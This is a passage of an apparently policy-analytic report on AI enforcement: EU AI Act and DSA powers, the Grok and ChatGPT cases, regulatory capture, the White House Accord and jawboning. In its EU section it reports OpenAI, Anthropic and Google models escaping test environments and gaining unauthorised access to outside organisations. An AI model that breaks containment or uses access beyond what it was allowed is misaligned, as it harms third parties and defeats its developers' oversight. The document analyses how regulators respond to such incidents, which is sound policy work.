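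The Commission nevertheless had no outcome to announce by 3 December, more than ten months after it opened the case. While the case is open, national regulators in the EU cannot act on the same suspected breaches under the Digital Services Act, as the law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains. This protects X from 27 inconsistent decisions, but it also prevents national regulators from using that law to move faster if the Commission is slow, whether because the case is hard or because of what Vergnolle describes as intense pressure from the US administration to enforce less.

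An earlier penalty also failed to make X cautious enough. The Commission had fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025, only weeks before the abuse began, for breaking the same law's transparency rules. That fine concerned a different issue and X had little time to react, so this is weak evidence against fines in general. A new EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. A specific ban does have a practical advantage over a duty to assess risks, because a regulator can check compliance by testing the tool.

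Regulators can combine speed with careful procedure more easily than the national responses suggest. A regulator could stop the image-editing function within days using the pictures themselves as evidence, give written reasons, and let the order lapse after a few weeks unless a court or a published test supported extending it. Investigators could then take as long as they needed to determine who was at fault. Neither the blocks in Southeast Asia nor the British and European investigations worked this way. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted quickly but published little that would let anyone check the results. Ofcom and the Commission may eventually publish detailed findings, but these will mostly concern a version of Grok that xAI has since changed.

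## How does the European Union escalate against providers of general-purpose models?

The European Commission's Grok case is based on the Digital Services Act. The AI Act gives the Commission separate powers over the companies that make general-purpose models. The AI Office exercises these powers on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission imposes the fines itself. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that this centralized enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed privacy enforcement across 27 national authorities.

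Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, secure them, report serious incidents and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples.

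### A year of duties without penalties

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and promises to continue them now that it can enforce the duties. Mätzler, who represents model providers, found the supervision in that first year very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

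Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Until then, a company can sell an older model that doesn't yet have to meet the rules alongside a newer one that does.

The first year worked like a cure period for every provider, regardless of its behaviour. Many used it to sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes how to comply. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while Meta has not signed. According to Christoph, signatories receive more trust under the Commission's guidelines, and other companies can expect more requests for information. This rewards a promise before anyone knows whether the company will keep it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed before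 their models got into other organisations' systems in 2026.

### What can start a case

The AI Office can monitor providers on its own initiative. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* also gives "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on a model, the right to complain. They must describe the facts and explain which rule the model's provider broke. They must also identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), although officials keep the complaint confidential. A small company may still hesitate to report a supplier it can't replace.

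Other people have fewer options. Those who work with a provider can use an anonymous whistleblower tool. Anyone can use the European Commission's AI Act complaints tool, but it excludes complaints about the duties on general-purpose models. A children's charity that found a dangerous fault in a model could therefore write to the AI Office, but would have no formal complaint procedure.

The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a group of 60 independent experts, mostly academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the most advanced class. SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) sets the threshold at a simple majority of the members, which is 31 votes when the panel is full. An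 alert doesn't oblige the Commission to use its powers, and the Commission can also use them without one.

### From questions to withdrawal

The first formal power is to request documents and other information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires officials to state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of the request, and the possible fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. The provider has to reply. The first requests, in August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that a company risks a fine for not replying only after a second request.

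The European Commission's next power is to examine the model itself. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when officials are investigating a systemic risk. The Commission must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for these cases. Commission officials can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including everything the provider's own employees can reach. They can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record their tests, so that it can't study the test questions and fix only the faults they reveal. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider their ties to any provider over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluation like this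 could verify compliance even for behaviour that outsiders can't observe, such as how a model acts inside the company.

The Commission's third power is to request that a provider meet its general duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue before using any of these powers. The Commission can close a case with binding commitments only if the provider of an advanced model offers them during talks about such changes and they are meant to reduce a systemic risk. For example, if a provider promised to run risky tests only on isolated computers and to let outside experts inspect them every three months, the Commission could make that promise legally binding and end the matter.

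Christoph compares this to competition law, in which companies settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules, and both sides avoid years of litigation. But Article 93, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, does not require anyone to test whether the provider keeps its promise, so even a binding commitment may bring only formal compliance. The commitment itself would have to require outside inspections like those in the example.

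The Commission could reopen its case against a provider that breaks a binding commitment, but the Act does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine. To impose a fine, the Commission would probably have to show that the provider had also infringed one of the Act's other rules.

### Which steps the Commission can skip

The Commission doesn't have to climb the whole ladder, but some steps do depend on earlier ones.

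| Step | What the Commission needs first |
|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Nothing; it is always optional |
| Request for information | A stated legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluation to check compliance | Insufficient information from the provider |
| Evaluation of a systemic risk | No earlier request for information |
| Order to meet general duties | A necessary and appropriate measure |
| Order to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation that raised serious, substantiated concern |
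| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | A necessary and appropriate measure |
| Interim measures | An urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement |
| Fine | Preliminary findings and a chance to reply |

Oddly, the law as worded requires the Commission to evaluate a model before making its provider add a safeguard against a systemic risk, but not before asking the provider to withdraw the model. A court would probably ask why a milder measure wasn't enough, so the Commission is likely to evaluate the model first unless the danger is urgent.

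In an emergency, the procedural rules let the Commission take interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. Italy's privacy authority used a similar power against ChatGPT.

A provider might argue in court that the Commission gave itself this power without authority from the legislature. The procedural rules rest on two articles of the AI Act, about evaluations and fines, and neither mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that the Act already allows it to restrict a model and to act urgently. No court has settled the question yet.

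### The provider's rights and the fine

Providers have procedural rights at every stage. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that these rights in the Act come from product safety law. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), an authority must give the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Before taking the measure, the authority must give the company at least 10 working days to be heard. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

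The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

The European Commission's *Article 101* applies this limit to four kinds of conduct: breaking the Act's rules, withholding or falsifying information, refusing access to a model, and failing to make requested changes. It does not contain the lower limit of 1 percent that Christoph gives for withholding information or access. A single limit makes sense because a company could otherwise save money by refusing to answer questions that would expose a serious violation.

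The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The provider has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages. It can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the rest of the file unredacted, under strict confidentiality, but not the Commission's internal papers. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

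The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information, request for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court, so a provider can't escape a fine by prolonging the talks until the period expires. But the procedural rules don't set a deadline for finishing the investigation.

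### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it received its powers. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that some providers did not receive the safety questions because officials had already been in close dialogue with them. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. In both cases, the Commission adjusted its approach to the companies' behaviour, as responsive regulation recommends.

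Two incidents that summer drew more attention to OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not name either company in her speech in Dublin that day. On 9 October, she had told the scientific panel that the first requests to the most advanced providers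 covered three topics, including security, and that the security topic included whether models run in environments they can't escape. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) describes both speeches.

The Commission may soon open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. It also cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had so far only sent the requests and was "currently assessing the replies". Officials also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

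Opening proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic would begin the formal process that can lead to a fine, but it would not mean that either company had broken the law. The Commission can already demand information, evaluate models and request changes without opening proceedings, so the main immediate effect would be to show both companies and their competitors that it is considering a fine.

The year without enforcement powers may complicate such a fine. OpenAI's duties already applied when it disclosed its breach, but the Commission could not impose penalties until 2 August 2026. The company could argue that a fine for conduct before that date would be retroactive. This defence would be weaker against any failure that continued past that date.

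### Does the Act cover tests inside a company?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for "research, development or prototyping activities" before releasing them. Both incidents happened during testing. If the models had not yet been released and the exclusion applies in full, providers' duties did not cover them, and the Commission would have no infringement to punish.

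Constantin reports that lawyers who favour this reading told Euronews the exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach. The wording of the definition supports them. There is also a practical argument for the exemption. Companies run tests to find dangerous behaviour before the public is exposed to it, and a company that risks a fine for what a test reveals may test less or report less of what it finds.

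People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Parts of the Act support this view. A provider that knows it is developing one of the most advanced models must notify the Commission, so some duties begin before release. Under Article 92, the AI Office can also raise internal testing and internal safeguards in a dialogue with a provider. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, though possibly as a precaution rather than because it thought the Act applied.

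The exemption ends when a provider releases a model, so it would be a poor defence for a company that was running further tests on a model its customers were already using. The lawyers' reading seems stronger for an unreleased model. Even then, the Commission can reasonably ask how a company contains its models, because the answer helps it assess the risks of those on the market. The exemption is therefore a bigger obstacle to a fine than to a request for information.

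The dispute also shows a limit of the Act's most severe sanction. The Commission can take a model off the European market, which would put financial pressure on the company. But the company could still test the same model in California, so the sanction wouldn't directly prevent another escape.

The answer also matters to other providers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. If the exemption covers all of these incidents, the Commission will have to rely on voluntary cooperation for one of the risks that worry it most, unless legislators change the Act.

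### A second ladder over ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, a week after the AI Office sent its first requests, the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. That law allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, twice the limit in the AI Act. The stricter duties, including yearly risk assessments, begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, so they did not yet apply to ChatGPT in early December.

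The Digital Services Act applies to ChatGPT as a service that the public uses, while the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to the OpenAI models behind it. If either law covers an agent that escapes during a test, it is the AI Act. Harmful advice to a teenager could fall under both, and a privacy authority might also have grounds to act.

The overlap gives the Commission more ways to escalate. If the research exemption or a court ruling blocks a case under one law, it may be able to use the other against a related fault in the public service. The prospect of a larger fine could also make OpenAI more willing to offer changes.

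A company has less reason to settle when the settlement covers only part of its legal exposure. A binding commitment that ends an AI Act case would not end an investigation under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI might hold back a concession in one case until it knows what the Commission wants in the other. Because the Commission enforces both laws, it could avoid this by negotiating a single set of changes for both cases. That would be much harder if separate authorities enforced the two laws.

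The overlap between the two laws could also reduce scrutiny. A recital in the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, covers models built into services designated under the Digital Services Act. It presumes that a company which manages its risks under the Digital Services Act has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks appear that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Loss of control during a test could well be such a risk. For other harms, a weak assessment under the Digital Services Act could make the Commission less likely to examine the model itself. X's published risk assessments, for example, left out Grok.

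### How well the design fits responsive regulation

As written, the AI Act meets most of the conditions for responsive regulation. The AI Office deals repeatedly with a small number of large providers, so each has a reputation with officials to protect. Officials can start with a conversation and try several intermediate measures before they need to withdraw a model. Binding commitments let them stop escalating when a provider cooperates, and the Commission must take them into account when it sets a fine. But the preference for dialogue risks regulatory capture.

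The Commission's ability to detect violations is less certain, because it has strong powers to inspect models but few people to use them. The evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents, so neither case shows that the AI Office could have discovered them by itself.

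This reliance on disclosure makes it hard to decide how large a penalty should be. Fining a provider for an incident it reported discourages others from reporting, but if the Commission does nothing, they may conclude that an honest report excuses careless testing. The Commission could reduce the fine for a provider that discloses an incident promptly and impose a much larger one on a provider that conceals a similar incident.

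Enforcement is also slow. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still reading the companies' answers, and providers can replace a model in less time. The interim measures could shorten the delay, but they require an apparent infringement, and the research exemption puts that in doubt. Providers may also doubt that the Commission would withdraw a leading model except in an emergency.

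It is too early to judge the results. By early December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months and had announced no fine or binding commitment under these rules. It has published nothing that shows whether the requests led OpenAI or Anthropic to contain their models better. The lack of an early fine would not prove that the system had failed. Christoph notes that the Commission opened several cases in the first year of the Digital Services Act without fining anyone, and believes those cases still made platforms take the law more seriously. A better early test will be whether the AI Office uses its access powers to check a provider's answers or accepts them as written.

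## When does a cooperative regulator become a captured one?

A regulator that prefers dialogue, as the AI Office does, risks capture, which means serving the firms it regulates at the public's expense. Ayres and Braithwaite took this risk seriously because their own advice increases it. They returned to the study of 96 Australian regulators that had led to the idea of the benign big gun. The study had also found that agencies were less likely to prosecute when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors to the same firms, and recruited many inspectors from that industry.

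These agencies may simply have had less need to prosecute, because repeated dealings make cooperation worthwhile, as in Scholz's game. But the finding could also reflect capture, since an inspector who visits the same company for years may come to see everything its way, or learn whether it would pay a bribe. Discretion carries a risk too, because an official who can accept a cleaner production process instead of a scrubber can also accept no improvement at all. The usual precautions against capture, such as rotating officials, writing narrow rules and giving each agency several industries, all make cooperation harder.

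### Helpful and harmful closeness

Ayres and Braithwaite added lobbying to Scholz's game and assumed that lobbying makes an official give some weight to the company's profits as well as to the public benefit. They call this "capture" even when it does good, and they distinguish three outcomes.

| Name in the book | Without lobbying | With lobbying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient capture | Both sides cooperate | Company cheats, regulator tolerates it | Public loses more than the company gains |
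| Zero-sum capture | Company cheats, regulator punishes | Company cheats, regulator tolerates it | Company gains, public loses, total uncertain |
| Efficient capture | Company cheats, regulator punishes | Both sides cooperate | Both gain |

Capture can be efficient because it lets a company cooperate safely. A regulator that doesn't care about a company's costs is tempted to exploit its cooperation, for example by accepting a cleaner process instead of a scrubber and then demanding the scrubber anyway. An official with some sympathy for the company won't do this.

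Scholz's figures show how easily the same sympathy can do harm. Suppose that removing 25 tons of sulphur is worth $1 million to the public. Exploiting a cooperative company and punishing a cheating one would each gain the public $1 million and cost the company $2 million. If officials consider only the current round, one who cares solely about the public will do both. One who gives the company's costs more than a third of the total weight will do neither, and a company that knows this will cheat.

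Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want regulators to develop a culture in which colleagues disapprove equally of exploiting an honest company and of letting a dishonest one off. A regulator's sympathy for a company would then depend on how the company behaves.

Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, argues that capture and collaboration differ only in degree, or in results that we can judge afterwards. Two of her examples involve the US Federal Aviation Administration. Since 1975 it has let airlines and their staff report most safety problems without penalty, and one researcher put the total at about 900,000 reports. But in 2003 an agency inspector apparently warned about cracks in Southwest Airlines' planes, and nothing happened because a more senior inspector was close to the airline's management. Agency staff also told the airline about inspections in advance.

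Reiss can't show that the reporting programmes made flying safer, since many other things changed too. But her examples suggest a clearer distinction than the one she draws. The programmes gave officials information they could not otherwise have had, while the friendship with Southwest kept them from acting on what they already knew. An outsider with access to the files could have seen that difference without waiting for an accident.

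### A third party at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for capture is tripartism, which would let public interest groups see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and sue or prosecute the firm under the same law. The group could be a trade union for workplace safety, or an association of car rental firms for the quality of cars.

For a chatbot, a children's charity could read the provider's test results and attend the meeting where officials agree on a fix. If the provider broke its promise and the regulator ignored this, the charity could expose the failure and itself take the provider to court. The regulator's leniency would no longer protect the provider, and officials would have to explain it.

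Tripartism also makes capture more expensive. If there were five such groups, and each cost as much to win over as the regulator, a company would have to pay six times as much for the same benefit. If a group's leaders sold out, its members could replace them or start a rival group.

Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that their case for tripartism was purely theoretical. Campaigners may demand more than the law requires, but Ayres and Braithwaite argue that they often do so because officials shut them out. A group that can't tell whether a company is complying does best to attack it regardless, while a group with full information can save its attacks for companies that cheat.

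Companies can also capture the groups. A group that depends on AI providers for grants, free access to models or its staff's next jobs would do little to protect the regulator from capture. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues more broadly that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that their reforms are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the public better.

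The more common problem may be that the third party is too weak to challenge the company. On American building sites that had joint safety committees, workers and managers agreed easily on most hazards. When they disagreed, managers sometimes announced a decision and the workers gave way. A charity facing an AI provider would be at a greater disadvantage, because it would need engineers and computing power to question the provider's tests. It would also have to keep some of what it learned secret, such as ways to get round a model's safeguards. Tripartism for AI would therefore need substantial public money for experts and strict confidentiality rules.

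### The revolving door

People often blame capture on the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and industry. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) tested this idea on Australian nursing-home inspectors. It found three separate attitudes that could each count as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes had in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness. An inspector could seem captured by one measure but not by another, so how common capture was depends on the measure used.

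Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. The other two attitudes were linked to hoping for a job in the industry rather than having had one. But neither attitudes nor careers explained much about how strictly inspectors actually enforced the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation and isn't a lasting trait, and they considered restrictions on hiring from or into the industry a flawed policy.

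The study is a reason not to judge officials by their CVs. It may apply less well to an official who negotiates alone with a large AI provider and has more room to act on personal sympathies. Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency, so a regulator can become softer over the years even if none of its staff change their views.

More recent research gives more reason to worry about the revolving door. Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* examined the careers of 1.9 million people in top positions at American firms. One in three public companies employed a former regulator, and companies tended to hire them around the time regulation increased or the company was fined. Firms more prone to cheating received fewer fines after such hires. The regulators' former colleagues may have been going easy on these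 firms, but the new employees may also have taught them to follow the rules or to hide violations better.

The revolving door between regulators and industry can lead to capture without a corrupt deal. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that officials and companies can learn from past behaviour and industry norms what to expect. Whistleblower protection helps against bribery but does little when there is no agreement to reveal. The paper also cautions that closing the revolving door has drawbacks. For AI regulators, the main one would be losing people who know how to read a provider's test report. Keeping new recruits off cases involving their former employers seems a better precaution than refusing to hire them.

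### Why AI regulators are at risk

AI regulation has most of the features that the Australian study linked to cooperation. A few providers make the leading models, and a small team of officials deals with them repeatedly. Most people who have trained such a model work for the providers, which can pay far more than a government. The providers also control much of the computing power that outsiders would need to test their claims.

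Secrecy makes capture harder to notice, because outsiders can't tell whether a private conversation was demanding or friendly. The AI Office holds its structured dialogues in private, and the letter that persuaded Indonesia to unblock Grok appears to be unpublished. A regulator may have good reason for this, since companies speak more freely in private.

Companies can also influence regulation before there is a rule to enforce. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts how companies might capture American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned control of information. The interviews record experts' concerns rather than how often companies succeed, but they suggest that a regulator could enforce a law strictly and still serve the industry if companies had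 decided which problems the law covered.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

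The Accord contained four commitments but no dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. The last column of the table suggests what outsiders would need to see to judge each step.

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders would need |
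|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Proof that the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, access and findings |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Specific controls and dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards and test results |
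| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | What the committee decided |

A company could meet every deadline and still comply only formally. For example, it could hire an auditor on 31 December and wait indefinitely for a report, because the auditors have no deadline.

The Accord resembles the lower part of an enforcement ladder, starting with a company's own monitoring, then an outside audit and a review by its board. These steps are all voluntary, so the Accord provides no harsher step for a company that fails its audit. Further steps may follow. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering making the framework binding. The government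 also has severe powers outside the Accord, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to shut off two models in June. The Accord has no moderate penalties to use after a missed promise, before the government resorts to such severe measures.

There is still a good case for the Accord. The companies accepted its dates within about two months, much faster than Congress usually passes a law. All six have the same deadlines, so a company that pays for an audit knows its main competitors have promised to do so too. A public promise can also have legal consequences, because consumer agencies may be able to treat a false claim about an audit as deceptive.

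The Accord could also develop into what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation. In that system, a company writes its own rules, the government approves and publishes them, and officials enforce them if the company doesn't. This suits a fast-moving industry because the people who know a model best write the rules for it. The signatories have so far agreed only to have internal standards. The Accord would be much stronger if officials reviewed and published those standards in January and could penalise a company for breaking them.

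The companies also choose their own auditors, who then have a reason to please them. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors whom factories had hired to measure their pollution routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers had other auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited polluted less. A model's safety is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, so a friendly auditor has even more room to judge generously. The White House could copy the Gujarat system by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors itself.

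The Accord also does not appear to involve a third party. Stan describes the December meeting as between the companies and the task force, and mentions no consumer, worker or safety group. Tripartism would give such a group the audit reports and a seat at the next meeting.

### Companies that ask for rules

Critics also accuse AI companies of capture when they ask for stricter rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy" based on fear-mongering. These critics argue that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a start-up, so they exaggerate the dangers to get such rules passed.

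Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

The exemption is a good answer for small companies, but a law could still hurt a large competitor with a different business, such as one that gives its models away. Even so, a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, so its motives don't show whether the rule is a good one. It is more useful to ask whether the rule reduces a real danger and whether a cheaper one would do the same.

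Companies can also capture policy by persuading governments not to regulate. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about missing, weak or lopsided rules. Their concern fits the Accord better than Sacks's does. Voluntary promises by six large companies impose no costs on start-ups, but they could make a binding law seem unnecessary.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing regulatory capture*, observe that many claims of capture have been neither proved nor disproved. One reason is that a captured regulator and a cooperative one look the same as long as companies obey the law. Both hold friendly meetings and rarely issue fines. The difference appears only when officials learn that a company has broken the law, so a low number of fines is poor evidence either way.

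To distinguish a cooperative regulator from a captured one, researchers would need a record of the failures the regulator knew about, including those that companies reported themselves. For each one, they could check how soon officials responded, whether they took stronger action when the company did nothing, and what reasons they gave if they didn't. They could also compare companies that employ former officials with companies that don't, but they would need an independent measure of violations to tell good behaviour from favouritism.

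Retests would show whether leniency was justified. If a regulator accepts a promise instead of imposing a penalty, and an outside laboratory later finds that the harmful answers have stopped, the leniency probably did no damage and may have avoided a lawsuit. If the answers continue and the regulator accepts another promise, capture becomes a more plausible explanation, though officials may also lack staff, legal powers or political support. Internal records could help distinguish these explanations. They might show that a minister overruled an official who asked for a penalty, which would suggest a lack of political support, or that an official warned the company about a coming test, which would suggest capture.

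## When does escalation become arbitrary?

An arbitrary regulator may be too harsh, or harsh only with the companies it dislikes, whereas a captured one is too easy on the companies it oversees. Five tests help identify arbitrary power: whether the regulator has a legal basis for acting, gives notice, explains its reasons, treats like cases alike, and is subject to review.

A measure has a legal basis if a law lets this authority take it against this company. The company has notice if it learns of the accusation and can answer it before the measure takes effect. Adequate reasons state the facts and explain why a milder measure wouldn't be enough. Like treatment means that companies in the same position can expect the same measure. Review means that someone independent can overturn the measure soon enough for the reversal to help the company. A measure that passes all five tests can still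 be a mistake, and an emergency may justify one that fails the notice test.

### The same violation, different treatment

Responsive regulation deliberately treats companies differently depending on how they cooperate, so it can be accused of unequal treatment. Suppose that a competitor's chatbot has the same fault as Pippin, the hypothetical chatbot that wrote crash diets for twelve-year-olds. Pippin's provider reports the problem, switches off diet advice that day and invites a laboratory to retest. The competitor denies everything for a month. Under responsive regulation, Pippin's provider gets a letter and the competitor gets a suspension. The competitor can complain that both companies broke the same law against harming children, but it was punished more harshly for its attitude toward officials.

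The usual defence of treating the two companies differently is that a company's conduct after a violation matters. The competitor's chatbot went on writing crash diets for another month, so it did more harm. The competitor's denial is also evidence that it will take more pressure to change the product. On this view, the regulator has applied the same rule to both companies by using the mildest measure likely to stop the harm in each case.

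A company's conduct should affect escalation only when it bears on the violation. Regulators should give a company credit for fixing the fault, answering questions accurately and letting outsiders test the product, but should not penalise it for criticising them, supporting particular politicians or going to court. Officials can easily confuse the two kinds of conduct, and van der Heijden's review found that some inspectors reacted partly to their general impression of a firm. The speed of a repair is also an imperfect sign of good faith, because a start-up with four employees may need a month for one that Google could finish in a day.

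Regulators can make escalation less arbitrary by publishing in advance what they count as cooperation, and by limiting how much cooperation, or the lack of it, can change the penalty for a given violation. Escalation is also arbitrary if it ignores conduct altogether. Chinese campaigns, for example, can put the same pressure on careful and careless platforms.

### Threats in place of rules

Much of the pressure on AI providers never becomes an order that a court could examine. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends this kind of pressure in fast-changing industries. An agency that makes a formal rule early regulates something that nobody understands yet, but if it waits for the facts, the rule may arrive after the harmful practice has become normal. A threat to act is quicker, and the agency can drop it when the facts change. Wu limits the argument to periods of high uncertainty, such as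 the years after an invention, and thinks informal procedures are much harder to justify in settled industries.

Wu was answering critics such as the law professor Lars Noah, who called agency threats an "intractable problem" because such wide discretion is hard to control. Brito (2014), responding to Wu, pointed out that agencies often choose informal methods to avoid the reviews that would slow them down. Bambauer, in *Against Jawboning*, examined governments that use threats "at the edge of or outside their authority" to influence what appears online, and found the practice pervasive and hard to reconcile with constitutional limits. Internet companies are easy targets because a platform earns almost nothing from any single post, so it has little reason to defend one against an angry official.

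The two sides are partly discussing different threats. If an official threatens to use a power the agency has, a company can refuse, wait for the order and challenge it in court. But no order will come if the agency lacks that power, and a company that gives in will never find out that it could have refused. Wu's case is much stronger for threats within an agency's authority, but it weakens as legislators pass AI laws, because officials then have formal powers to use.

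In *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper*, Bambauer later proposed a test that fits this distinction. Courts would consider the threat, the authority that might justify it and the official's power to carry it out.

The US Supreme Court distinguished persuasion from coercion in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it and had offered one of them leniency over unrelated violations in return. The court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the constitutional protection of free speech. Officials may criticise a group and urge companies to avoid it. *Jawboning Little Tech*, by a16z, an investment firm that backs AI start-ups, describes the test for coercion as whether someone could reasonably understand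 the official's words, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

The ruling doesn't ban private conversations between regulators and companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jawboning in the Era of New Governance* notes that in *Bantam Books*, a 1963 case about a state commission that pressed distributors to drop certain books, the Supreme Court said agencies need not "renounce all informal contacts". Scholars still disagree about how much pressure is too much. According to Jotwell, the law professor Genevieve Lakier thinks coercion can be unconstitutional even if the company could reasonably have resisted it, while Lakier's reviewer suspects that courts may still consider how hard it would have been to resist.

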